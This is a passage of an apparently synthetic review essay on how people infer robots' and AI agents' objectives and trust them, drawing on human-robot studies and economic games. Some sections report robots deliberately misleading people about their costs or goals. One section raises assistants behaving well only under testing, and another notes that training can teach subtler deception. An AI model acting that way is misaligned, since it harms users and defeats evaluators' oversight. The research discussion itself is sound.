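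In the main example, a person and a robot are setting a table. Both want more plates on it, and each would rather the other carried them. If the person knew how little the robot minds carrying plates, the robot would bring all four and she would bring none. Instead, it brings one and stops. The trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two plates herself. The table ends up with three plates instead of four, and her total reward falls from 4 to 2, while the robot's rises from 2.4 to 2.8.

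The same trick can work even on a fully rational person who knows that the robot may be trying to influence her. It works if she starts out with no idea how much the robot minds carrying plates, and fails only if she already has good reason to think that the robot doesn't mind much. Suspicion therefore doesn't protect her unless she also has some independent knowledge of what such robots are like.

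Losey and Sadigh then simulated a person and a robot pushing a table, and compared three assumptions the robot might make about the person. It could act as if she already knew its objective, as if it could make her believe anything, or as if she were learning about its objective from its actions and trusted them. In the last case, the robot began by pulling the table the wrong way, which misled her into thinking it cared little about the goal, so she took over. This improved the outcome for the robot and, in this task, for her as well. The approach worked only if she learned from the robot's actions. With simulated people who didn't, it could leave the robot worse off than the other two approaches.

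Finally, ten volunteers helped a robot keep a simulated pendulum upright. One version of the robot always helped, and the other unbalanced the pendulum at the start to get the volunteer more involved. Volunteers did get more involved with the second version, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. On a seven-point scale for whether the robot wanted the pendulum upright and shared their objective, they gave the first version an average of 5.6 and the second 3.45, though they felt they understood both about equally well.

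The second robot had two aims: an upright pendulum and more involvement from the volunteer. Losey and Sadigh conclude that it misled people, because it shared their goal of keeping the pendulum upright, but people who said its objective differed from theirs were partly right. With ten participants and a scripted trick, the study is suggestive at most, though it is a useful warning that people can feel they understand a machine's goal when they have misread it.

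### Whether reputation keeps an adviser honest

One reply is that people have long experience of speakers who gain from being believed. Sperber and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that vigilance probably evolved alongside human communication. Listeners who check claims and remember who misled them make deception risky, because a liar who gets caught may lose friends, customers or a career. If most speakers want to avoid that, people can reasonably believe much of what they hear.

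This protection has a limit that is easy to calculate. Honesty pays when

P(caught) × value of future trust > gain from deceiving now

Suppose the traveller's future business is worth $400 to the site. A 20 percent commission on the $1,300 flight is $260, so honesty pays only if the chance that she will find out and leave is more than 65 percent. At a 1 percent commission, a chance of a little over 3 percent is enough. If the site could take $990 from her bank account, the threat of losing her would never be enough, because her future business is worth less than that. Only a penalty from outside the relationship, such as prosecution or the loss of other customers, could make honesty pay. Hardin's example of selling a house on an unenforceable promise has the same structure.

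Someone also has to be able to catch a machine adviser giving bad advice. The traveller will rarely discover that she overpaid, but researchers can detect the problem with repeated tests like those of Wu and colleagues, which nobody could run on a human travel agent. If they test the version that people use, and users hear about the results, a machine's reputation could rest on better evidence than a person's. The results would be misleading, however, if the assistant could tell a test from a real booking and behaved well only in tests. Btesh and colleagues' participants were similarly more obliging when the other character could observe them.

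The traveller might ask another AI system to check the advice for her. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested how well six recent models resist bad advice during tasks such as choosing among online listings that included a real scam. A malicious adviser, also a language model, lowered their average success rate by about 41 percentage points, from roughly 71 percent. But when asked to score the advised action, the models rated malicious suggestions below zero on average and helpful ones above zero. Using these scores to decide when to follow the adviser restored most of the lost performance. A second system may therefore be a useful check, but only if it is instructed to evaluate each recommendation explicitly before acting on it.

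The penalty for deception also has to reach whatever produces the behaviour. A human adviser who gets caught bears the loss personally and can decide to stop. When an assistant gets caught, the companies behind it lose business, but sometimes the wrong company does. The developer of the model may take the blame even though the site collected the commission. A bad reputation also does little to deter deception if the site can swap in another model under the same name, or if the traveller has no alternative.

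Even a developer that wants to protect its reputation has to find the cause and retrain the model. If it penalises only the misleading answers its testers notice, training may teach the model to mislead in ways they miss. Reputation would protect the traveller much as it does when she deals with people if independent testers could catch subtle deception, if the results stayed attached to the model she was using, and if the company that could fix the problem lost more from exposure than it gained from her mistake.

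## Experiments that vary a robot's or game agent's objective

Engineers who build a robot or a game-playing program write its reward function, so they can change its objective and see how people respond. Researchers have used such experiments to study whether people can tell from an agent's behaviour what it is optimising, and whether they trust it more when its objective matches their own.

The studies date from 2017 to 2026. Their agents include a simulated car, programs that move around a grid, and an adviser that makes only yes-or-no recommendations. None of the agents is a chatbot, and some used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

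### Learning a car's priorities from examples

When a self-driving car has to change lanes to make a turn and another car is in the way, a passenger would like to know whether her car will speed up and cut in or brake and merge behind. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to teach people to predict this for a simulated car by showing them examples of its driving. The car's reward function was a weighted sum of five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, change of speed, turning and distance from its goal. The weights determined how much risk the car took to save time.

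Most driving reveals little about these weights, because a cautious car and an aggressive one behave the same on an empty road. So the researchers had an algorithm search 21,216 traffic situations for the most informative ones. For each situation, it worked out what the car would do, then used Bayes' rule to calculate how much seeing this would raise the probability an observer assigns to the correct weights.

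The choice of examples depends on what the observer can notice. A perfect observer needs only one example, because every other set of weights would produce at least a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so the researchers also modelled less exact observers. In the version that worked best, the observer rules out a set of weights only if it would produce a visibly different path.

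After the examples, participants saw six new situations with four possible paths in each, and picked the path that best matched the car's style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which counted as positive if they were right and negative if they were wrong. The analysis covered 161 people recruited online. Those who saw examples chosen for the less exact observer scored reliably higher than those who saw the single example chosen for a perfect observer. The comparison somewhat favors the model of the less exact observer, because the researchers picked it as the best of five such models after seeing the results.

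Examples chosen for the less exact observer did not reliably work better than eight random ones. Participants who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, expected it always to merge in front, and did worse on merging than participants who had seen no merging. Huang and colleagues then included examples of both kinds of behaviour in each type of situation. With this change, the chosen examples worked better than the random ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, before correction for multiple comparisons).

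These mistakes suggest that people partly learn what an agent does instead of what it is trying to achieve. Likewise, if a traveller has only used her assistant in weeks when the cheapest flight also paid the highest commission, she may conclude that it always books the cheapest flight.

### Guessing which goal an agent is pursuing

The maze experiments described earlier compared people's judgments with a model's. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) also compared people's judgments with the agent's actual goal. They showed 200 online workers part of an agent's path through a small grid and asked which of two goals it was heading for. Each worker judged 25 paths. The workers were right 59 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

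Some of these errors may have been unavoidable, since the first few steps of a path can fit either goal. But a model that assumed every agent takes the shortest route matched the workers' inferences only 50 percent of the time. A model that had learned from the moves of real players, who often wander, matched them 58 percent of the time.

Neither figure is impressive next to the correlations of 0.8 or 0.9 in the earlier experiments, but those were correlations with the average of many people's judgments. Averaging cancels out much of the noise in individual answers, and the traveller has only her own judgment to go by.

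Yu and colleagues then trained agents to make their goals easier to recognize. Each agent earned its usual reward for reaching a goal, plus a bonus that grew with the probability a simulated observer gave to its true goal. The observer was programmed to expect either shortest routes or the more erratic movements of real players. Another 300 workers saw between four and eight moves and earned three cents for each goal they identified. They were right about 55 to 60 percent of the time with ordinary agents, and significantly more often with the newly trained ones. They did best with agents trained using the observer that expected realistic movements.

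Readable behaviour also helped people work with an agent. In another experiment, 400 workers each played 30 games with one of five kinds of agent and earned five cents whenever both players reached the same type of goal, such as a star. Teams did best with an agent whose training accounted for how a partner would interpret its moves. In one layout, this agent first moved up towards the star, and 10 of 12 participants went to the star as well. An agent trained only by playing with copies of itself first moved down, which was ambiguous, and 5 of 13 participants reached the same type of goal as the agent.

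In these games, the person and the agent always earned the same reward, so "intention" meant which goal the agent was heading for, and its concern for the other player was never in doubt. The agent also had no reason to hide its goal. If the agent's interests differed from the person's, a designer could use the same model of the observer to make the agent misleading, like Losey and Sadigh's robot that pretended to find carrying plates hard.

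People find it even harder to notice that an objective leaves something out. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied this with a real robot arm that carried a mug across a table. The arm had learned its reward function from demonstrations that neglected one of four aims, such as staying away from a laptop. Twelve participants, who knew all four aims, then gave it further demonstrations. In one condition, they first watched the arm act on what it had learned. In another, the arm named the aim it was uncertain about, and in a third it gave no guidance.

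When participants only watched the arm, the learned reward function got slightly worse, by 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as with no guidance (0.018). When the arm named the neglected aim, the reward function improved by 0.021. These changes are small, and the comparison is not quite even, because the learning method gave extra weight to the named aim when participants were known to be attending to it. Still, participants evidently didn't correct the gap just from seeing the robot's behaviour, even though they knew what it was supposed to do.

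### A robot that weighs safety against speed

People can trust an agent whose objective they can't identify, or distrust one whose objective matches theirs. To test whether a match raises trust, researchers need a task in which a robot's objective can differ from a person's. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated search for gunmen in a town.

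Participants guided a soldier through 40 sites. At each one, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and a separate software agent recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Using the armoured robot took about 15 seconds, but a soldier who met a gunman without it lost 5 points of health. Participants made the final decision. They wanted to finish quickly and keep the soldier healthy, and each could decide how much one aim mattered relative to the other. The reward function was

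R = −w × (health lost) − (1 − w) × (time lost)

where w is the weight on health, from 0 to 1. This is different from a welfare weight, because it describes how someone ranks outcomes for the mission and says nothing about whose interests count.

The recommending agent used one of three strategies. In the first, it assumed that the participant shared its weights. In the second, it learned the participant's weights and used them to predict the participant's behaviour and trust, but still based its advice on its own weights. In the third, it learned the participant's weights and adopted them. It learned the weights by applying Bayes' rule to the participant's decisions. For example, a participant who repeatedly sent in the armoured robot against the agent's advice probably gave health a high weight.

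The participants, all University of Michigan students, each completed a mission with each strategy without being told which one was in use. They used a slider to rate their trust in the agent's recommendations after each site and filled in a trust questionnaire after each mission.

Bhat and colleagues ran the experiment twice. With the first 30 participants, the agent started from an estimate of people's weights based on earlier participants. With the other 24, it started with no information about their weights. The table shows the average results.

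| | Assumes the same weights | Learns, but keeps its own | Learns and adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate (30 people)** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| **No starting information (24 people)** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
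| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance, from 0 to 100 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the agent had no good starting estimate, adopting the participant's weights raised average trust by 0.20 to 0.23, a large effect of one standard deviation (0.20) or slightly more. Questionnaire scores differed similarly, with about 61 out of 100 for the agent that adopted the participant's weights and 35 for each of the others. Learning what participants wanted made little difference to trust if the agent didn't act on it.

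When the agent started with a good estimate of participants' priorities, adapting brought no such benefit. Most participants cared more about health than about time, and the agent's weights were already close to theirs. Participants said they were less willing to rely on the agent that adopted their weights than on the one that assumed they shared its own (averages of 3.7 and 4.3 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adopting agent's small adjustments made it less predictable.

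Participants in the first experiment trusted an agent that adopted their weights about as much as one whose own weights happened to be close to theirs, as would be expected if they judged the recommendations and not the reason behind them. An agent that adopts a person's weights comes close to acting on her behalf, while one with similar weights only pursues the same outcomes. This difference might have mattered if participants' priorities had changed during the mission, since only the adopting agent would have updated its weights to match.

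### Why a mismatch mattered mainly at high risk

In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the same researchers asked when differences in weights matter. They simulated the same task with many combinations of weights in two towns, one with threats at 30 percent of sites and the other with threats at 70 percent. Mismatched weights lowered trust in both towns, but much more in the more dangerous one.

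The numbers in the simulation show why. Meeting a threat unprotected costs 10 units of health, and using the armoured robot costs 10 units of time. If p is the chance of a threat, protection is worth having when

w × 10 × p > (1 − w) × 10, or p > (1 − w) / w

A person who puts a weight of 0.7 on health wants protection whenever the chance of a threat is above 43 percent. An agent that weights health and time equally never recommends protection, because the chance of a threat would have to be above 100 percent. The two disagree only at sites that look dangerous, so the difference in their weights changes the advice more often in the dangerous town.

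The simulated person's trust rises if the recommended action turned out at least as well, by her own weights, as the alternative would have, and otherwise it falls. If there was a threat, her penalty for going in unprotected was 0.7 × 10 = 7, while her penalty with protection would have been 3. If there was no threat, going in unprotected carried no penalty. The equal-weight agent's advice therefore succeeds at every site without a threat and fails at every site with one, which gives it a success rate of 70 percent in the safer town and 30 percent in the dangerous one. An agent that has learned her weights does well in both towns because it recommends protection where the drone reports a high chance of a threat, and these reports are usually accurate.

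The same rule can make her distrust an agent whose objective matches hers exactly. If both give health a weight of 0.95, protection is worthwhile whenever the chance of a threat is above about 5 percent, so the agent recommends it almost everywhere. In the safer town, about 70 percent of the sites have no threat, and each time she sees that the protection wasted time. She judges the advice by that outcome, even though it was sensible given what the agent knew. Bhat and colleagues found that trust in this case was generally very low.

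The simulated person trusts any agent that gives her good results by her own standards, and a mismatch in goals matters only because it leads to worse advice. The simulation therefore supports the reasoning behind the decision rule, that differences in goals matter more when they can do more damage. It can't show that people care about an agent's goals apart from the results.

The contrast between high and low risk comes entirely from the simulation. Bhat and colleagues also report human results, with the same figures as their earlier experiment with 24 participants, in which 23 of the 40 sites contained threats. These results confirm that a mismatch can lower trust in a fairly dangerous town, but participants never searched a safe one. Participants also risked a simulated soldier's health rather than their own money or safety.

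### Partners that care about the other player

The searchers and their adviser were on the same side, but in the game that McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, one player can gain at the other's expense. In Coins, two players of different colours move around a small room and collect coins of either colour. A player earns one point for each coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Both do best if they take only their own colour, although each has an incentive to take every coin.

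The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning with the objective

U = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × other player's reward

Selfish agents had an angle θ of 0° (a welfare weight w of 0), so only their own reward counted. Prosocial agents had an angle of 45° (a w of 1), which weighted both players' rewards equally, at about 0.71. Taking the other player's coin was worth 1 to a selfish agent, but 0.71 − 2 × 0.71 = −0.71 to a prosocial one. The selfish agents learned to grab every coin, and the prosocial agents learned to leave the other player's coins alone.

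McKee and colleagues also varied ability by replacing half of some agents' moves with random ones. The four resulting agents were skilled and clumsy versions of the selfish and prosocial types. In the first study, 101 people each played twelve one-minute rounds with these agents, for ten cents a point. After each round, they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was, and after every two rounds they said which of the two agents they preferred.

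People noticed the difference in objectives, giving prosocial agents an average warmth rating of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.75 for selfish ones. In Yu and colleagues' grid, people were nearly guessing. They did far better here, probably because the agents' behaviour revealed more about their objectives. An agent gave up points when it repeatedly walked past a participant's coins and hurt her when it took them.

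But participants didn't read the objectives perfectly. They rated clumsy agents slightly warmer overall than skilled ones, although clumsiness had nothing to do with how much an agent cared. A clumsy selfish agent presumably seemed nicer because it took fewer coins. Participants also described selfish agents as hostile or taunting, and one wrote, "They were being hateful and mean to me". But the selfish agents' objective included no ill will. They took a participant's coins for the points and gave no weight to her loss, whereas a hostile agent, with a negative weight on her welfare, would have given up points to hurt her. Both kinds of agent would take her coins, so to tell them apart she would have needed to see them in situations where hurting her earned them nothing.

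### How much warmth predicts beyond the score

Participants preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. This is expected, because they also earned more with agents that left their coins alone. McKee and colleagues therefore compared how well participants' scores, which agents they had met, and their ratings of warmth and competence each predicted their preferences.

They did this in three studies. The second, with 99 people, raised all the payoffs by two points so that nobody could lose points, and paid two cents a point. The third tested behaviour by having each of 301 people play one round with one agent, rate it, and then choose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. For the first and third studies, the table gives R², which measures how much of the variation in preferences each set of predictors explains.

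| Predictor | Stated preference (101 people) | Choice to play again (301 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's score | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Which agents they met | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Ratings of warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Ratings explained more of the variation in preferences than scores did in both studies. The gap was large in the second study, where ratings explained about half of the variation. Ratings and scores were tested in separate models, so the gaps don't show exactly how much warmth adds to the score. But when the researchers put score and ratings into the same model, warmth still predicted preferences, and the ratings improved the predictions in all three studies.

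Perceived warmth mattered more than perceived competence. In the third study, each additional point of warmth multiplied the odds of choosing to play with the agent again by 2.1. For someone otherwise equally likely to stay or leave, this raises the chance of staying from 50 to about 68 percent. Perceived competence had no reliable effect on this choice. In the first two studies, participants liked an agent somewhat less the more competent it seemed, which the researchers had not expected. This is possibly because a skilled selfish player takes more of the participant's coins than a clumsy one. Participants did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled one.

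### Matching objectives or better results?

People may prefer agents with good intentions because they expect to earn more with them, which is a simpler explanation than that they value good intentions in themselves. A single score is a noisy measure of how good a partner is, because only about 18 coins appear in a one-minute round and chance decides their colours and positions. Suppose a participant collects nine coins but loses six points because the agent takes three of hers, so she scores 3. In another round, she gets only three coins because few appear near her, but the agent leaves hers alone, so she scores 3 again. If she wants to earn as much as possible, she should prefer the second agent, because the first agent is more likely to take her coins again than she is to have the same bad luck again.

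Warmth ratings may predict preferences better than scores because they capture how the agent behaved, and behaviour is a better guide to future earnings than one result. In the third study, which agent a participant had met was alone a better predictor of her choice than her score, which fits this explanation. Under that study's payoffs, she also earned two points each time the agent took a coin of its own colour, so even a participant with no interest in the agent's intentions had a reason to keep a prosocial partner.

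Another weakness of the ratings is that the same people rated an agent's warmth and then said whether they wanted to play with it, so those who liked it for some other reason may have rated it as warmer. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between the agents' objectives, because the experimenters set the objectives and assigned the agents at random. It is therefore well established that people playing this game prefer an agent that gives weight to their reward, but it is less clear whether they choose it because they believe it cares.

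In the search task, trust rose by a full standard deviation when the objectives matched. The average team score also rose, from 46 to 52 out of 100. This was not a reliable improvement, but 24 people are too few to rule out a modest one, so matching objectives may have improved results as well as trust. The drone's report usually gave participants enough information to decide for themselves, so they could ignore bad recommendations and perform about as well.

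Participants could still see that the recommendations were worse. Before giving each trust rating, they saw the recommendation, their own choice and whether there had been a threat. They rejected about 12 of the mismatched agents' 40 recommendations, compared with 4 of the adopting agent's. They probably trusted the adopting agent more because its advice suited them. Bhat and colleagues didn't ask what participants thought the agent was trying to do, so some may have thought it gave unwelcome advice because it was incompetent.

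People can also prefer a partner for reasons that have little to do with its goals or results. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people played a target game with several AI partners, two of which differed only in whether they prioritized high-value or low-value targets. Objective productivity poorly predicted which partners people preferred, and people liked partners that left them something meaningful to do. An agent that pursued the right targets could therefore still be unpopular if it took all of them itself.

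Most experiments with robots and game agents change the agent's objective, its behaviour and the benefit to the person together, so they don't separate objectives from results. To do that, an experiment would have to hold the agent's actions constant and change only what people believe about its aims, or keep people's earnings equal across agents with different objectives. It would also have to ask people what they think the agent wants.

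Even changing the objective is harder with language models. McKee and colleagues could set an agent's concern for others with a single number, but the models in Wu and colleagues' flight test responded very differently from one another to the same sponsorship instruction. Researchers who give a language model a new objective therefore have to check what it does before they can say whether people judged its aims correctly.

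## Economic games between people and machines

Economic games let researchers separate people's beliefs about an agent's aims from the results it gives them. In these games, the players' choices determine how much money each of them earns. Players often choose before they see what a partner does, so a researcher can describe the same partner in different ways and compare how people treat it.

### Four games

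In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), each player gets 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the partner does, so someone who cooperates with a stranger she will never meet again probably cares how many points he gets and expects him to cooperate too.

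In a trust game, a truster can hand money to a responder. The amount grows before the responder receives it, and the responder then decides how much to give back. Handing money over suggests that the truster expects a fair return. Giving some back suggests that the responder cares about the truster or feels indebted to them.

In a public goods game, several players pay into a pot, and the experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among them. The group earns the most if everyone pays in, but each player earns the most by paying nothing. Contributions therefore reflect what people expect of the group and how much they care about it.

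In a p-beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction p of the average, often two-thirds. With that fraction, a player who expects an average of 50 should pick about 33. If she expects the others to do the same, she should pick about 22, and so on down to zero. Her number shows how many steps of this reasoning she expects from the others.

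Players in the prisoner's dilemma can make the same choice for different reasons. Suppose a player gives her partner's points a welfare weight of w. If she is certain he will cooperate, cooperating is worth 30 + 30w to her and defecting is worth 37, so she cooperates if w is above 0.23. With a weight of 0.5, she cooperates if she thinks there is at least a 47 percent chance that he will. With a weight of 0.3, she has to be about 85 percent sure. If she defects on a machine, it may be because she expects it to defect, or because she doesn't care what it earns, even though she expects it to cooperate.

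### Do people expect machines to cooperate?

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player beauty contest for a prize of £3, which tied winners split equally. They played first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average number they chose fell from 29 against people to 23 against the models, and the count of students choosing zero rose from three to eleven.

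Six of the eleven explained that the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone would share the prize, and one expected the models to cooperate at least with each other. The evidence that people expected cooperation therefore comes from five of 72 students. Cooperation is also an odd thing to expect in this game, because the total prize is £3 no matter how many people share it.

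Some of the difference may have come from practice, since participants played every game against people before the game against the models. In one of the four sessions, they played the comparable game against people first. Without that session, the drop in the average was no longer statistically significant, and the rise in zeros was only borderline significant.

The students who chose zero were also wrong about these models, since ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 had both chosen 50. If a player picks zero against two opponents at 50, the target is about 22 and she wins, as she would with any other number below 50. So these students won the whole prize with a false belief about their opponents, and winning alone would have given them no reason to doubt it.

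### Expecting cooperation without returning it

People may expect a machine to cooperate and still take advantage of it. Researchers use the term "algorithm exploitation" for people's greater willingness to exploit a cooperative machine than a cooperative person. A 2021 study found it among Americans. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the study with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans.

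Each participant played one game once, against either a person or an AI agent. In the trust game, the truster could end the game immediately, which gave both players 30 points, or let the responder decide. The responder could then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the truster with none. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same role had. The researchers described the AI as developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are.

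| | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust game** | | | | |
| Trusters who cooperated | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Responders who cooperated in return | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | | | | |
| Expected the partner to cooperate | 59% | 51% | 48% | 45% |
| Cooperated | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Cooperated, among those who expected it of the partner | 71% | 54% | 73% | 70% |

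The clearest evidence comes from the responders, who already knew that their partner had taken a risk and cooperated. Doubts about the partner's intentions therefore cannot explain why only 34 percent of Americans returned an AI's cooperation, compared with 75 percent who returned a person's. If w is the weight a responder gave to her partner's payoff, cooperating was worth 70 + 70w to her and defecting was worth 100. To cooperate, she needed a w of at least 0.43 or an equally strong sense of obligation.

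American trusters, by contrast, were about as willing to risk their own money on an AI as on a person, and they seem to have expected the AI to treat them decently.

Guilt may explain part of the difference between the countries. Participants who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average in the United States and 2.5 in Japan, on a scale from 0 to 6. Greater confidence in the machine doesn't seem to explain the difference, because participants in Japan who predicted that the AI would cooperate were less sure of that prediction than Americans were.

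Japan may still have a smaller version of the same effect. Responders there cooperated at a rate ten percentage points lower with the AI than with people, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. Karpus and colleagues also compared participants by country of residence, so they can't tell what about living in Japan made the difference. They collected the Japanese data in 2021, before ChatGPT, when few participants could have had much experience talking with a capable machine.

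### Who gets the machine's money?

A responder who keeps 100 points may think that a machine has no use for 70. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) looked at the instructions of 160 earlier experiments and found that 132 didn't tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. They then ran an experiment with 1,198 Americans, 899 of whom made decisions, and varied who received those earnings.

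Some participants played a dictator game, in which the partner has no say, so expectations about the partner can't affect the decision. Others played a game in which the partner first made a kind or an unkind move. In both games, participants repeatedly chose between two divisions of money, one better for themselves and the other more generous. The table shows how often they chose the more generous one.

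| Partner | Who receives the partner's earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 29.9% |
| Machine | A person not involved in the game | 24.3% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants are not told | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much participants would pay to help a partner who was earning less than they were. They would give up about 53 pence to raise a human partner's earnings by £1, and about 31 pence if the partner was a machine whose earnings went to a person. If no person benefited, they would give up practically nothing and also stopped rewarding kind moves.

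People evidently care about the person who gets the money and very little about the machine, but they may still think a machine can have goals. In an earlier survey that von Schenk and colleagues cite, people mostly denied that machines need or desire money (average agreement was 26 out of 100), but they tended to agree that a machine can behave as if it desires money when someone has programmed it to (65 out of 100). People can thus use a utility function to predict what a machine will do without thinking that its utility matters.

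A more mundane explanation for the low figures is that nobody receives the money a machine "keeps", so participants may have thought that giving it any would be a waste. The researchers classified 55 percent of those in the condition where nobody was paid as "spiteful", but this seems the wrong word when nobody loses anything. A better test of whether people care about a machine's goals would use something that helps the machine reach those goals, such as extra computing time to finish a task.

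About 42 percent of the participants who weren't told where the money went said that it wasn't paid out at all. Only 18 percent said so among 150 other people who read the same instructions but had nothing to gain. The players may have convinced themselves that their selfishness was harmless. Outside the laboratory, a commercial machine's earnings usually go to a company, so the belief that nobody loses is usually false.

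### Changing only what people believe the agent wants

Participants in the Coins game had to infer from an agent's moves whether it cared about their points, but Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, told participants what the other player wanted. Their 400 participants, a representative sample of US residents, read that the other player was either a human or an AI agent. The researchers described this player either as a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or as an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them", and rated its skill at the game as 1 or 10 out of 10.

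Participants then played one round of a trust game. They had ten tokens, worth a penny each, and could send any number of them to the other player. Each token tripled on the way, so participants gained by sending tokens only if the other player returned more than a third of what arrived.

Participants sent an average of 6.3 tokens to players described as having their interests at heart and 4.2 to the others. They sent 5.6 tokens to skilled players and 4.9 to unskilled ones, a much smaller difference. Warmth mattered more than skill when the other player was an AI, although Samson and Zaleskiewicz had expected the opposite.

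Participants sent 6.3 tokens to a warm player, whether human or AI. When the player was self-interested, they sent 4.9 tokens to a human but only 3.5 to an AI. They seem to have been especially wary of a machine with its own interests, rather than distrustful of machines in general. The evidence that the AI label mattered more for self-interested players is fairly weak, though (p = 0.04), and needs replication.

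This is close to a direct test of whether beliefs about an agent's aims affect trust, because participants saw no behaviour before they chose. "Wants what's best for you" most naturally describes a high welfare weight, but a participant could also take it to mean that the agent would do what she asked. The descriptions also changed "partner" to "opponent", which may have lowered trust by itself.

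Participants sent slightly more to skilled players, with no sign that this depended on what those players wanted. This is puzzling because a skilled player who wants only what's best for itself should keep everything, so its skill is no reason to send it more. Participants may have treated skill as a generally good quality without asking what the player would use it for. Someone makes a similar mistake by choosing a travel assistant for its cleverness without asking whom it works for.

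The experiment also doesn't show that people were right to trust the warm players. The participants' only evidence of warmth was what the researchers told them, and any company can claim that its assistant wants what's best for you.

### Why a fair agent can do better than a kind one

People cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine than with a human, a finding known as the "machine penalty". In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that an agent that always cooperates does not get the most cooperation, although it might be expected to if people trust agents that mean well.

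The researchers recruited 1,152 students in China and had each play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every round. Before choosing, each player sent two messages to the other. In the main part of the experiment, participants knew whether their partners were people or machines. The machines ran on GPT-4, with instructions to be cooperative, selfish or fair. A fair agent balanced its own interest against the joint interest, giving slightly more weight to its own. The cooperative agents cooperated almost every time, the selfish ones mostly defected, and the fair ones mostly cooperated but sometimes broke a promise to do so.

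Participants cooperated with fair agents about as often as with people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents and about one standard deviation less with selfish ones.

Expectations about the agent's next move cannot explain this. With the payoffs in the earlier calculation, people should be most willing to cooperate when they are surest their partner will, which would favour the cooperative agents. Participants also rated these agents as more trustworthy than humans. Some seem to have trusted the agents and exploited them anyway, as the American responders did. The study took place in China, so algorithm exploitation isn't confined to Western countries.

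Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents behaved more like people, who cooperate but not unconditionally, and so led participants to apply the norms that people follow with each other. Participants did believe that others cooperated most with the fair agents, and this belief was the best predictor of their own cooperation. But they reported the belief after the game, when those who had cooperated may have assumed that others had too.

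The researchers also report that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. This does not show that breaking promises helps, because the agents that never broke them were mostly the cooperative ones, which also had different instructions and wrote different messages. Any of these differences could explain the result. An experiment could settle this by giving two agents the same instructions and messages and having one of them break promises at random.

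### Cooperating because the partner is predictable

When players meet repeatedly, even someone who cares nothing for a machine can gain by cooperating with it. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, each game had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted five rounds on average. Against a partner that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move, always cooperating earns an average of 150 points, while always defecting earns 105 (37 in the first round and 17 in each later one). Against a partner that always cooperates, however, always defecting earns more than cooperating, with an average of 185 points.

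The player doesn't have to be very sure that her partner will cooperate. If it either plays tit-for-tat or always defects, she can cooperate once and stop if it defects. She loses 17 points if it always defects and gains 45 if it plays tit-for-tat, so cooperating first raises her expected score if the chance of tit-for-tat is above 27 percent.

Messages can help a player find out what kind of partner she has. In *Cooperating with machines*, a 2018 experiment by Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, people played repeated games with each other or with an algorithm that could send messages from a fixed list. Participants didn't know whether their partner was human. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both kinds of pair, and many participants couldn't tell the algorithm from a person.

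However, knowing that a partner is a bot can affect whether people cooperate. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, who varied both whether the partner was a person or a bot and what participants were told about it. Bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew their partner was a bot.

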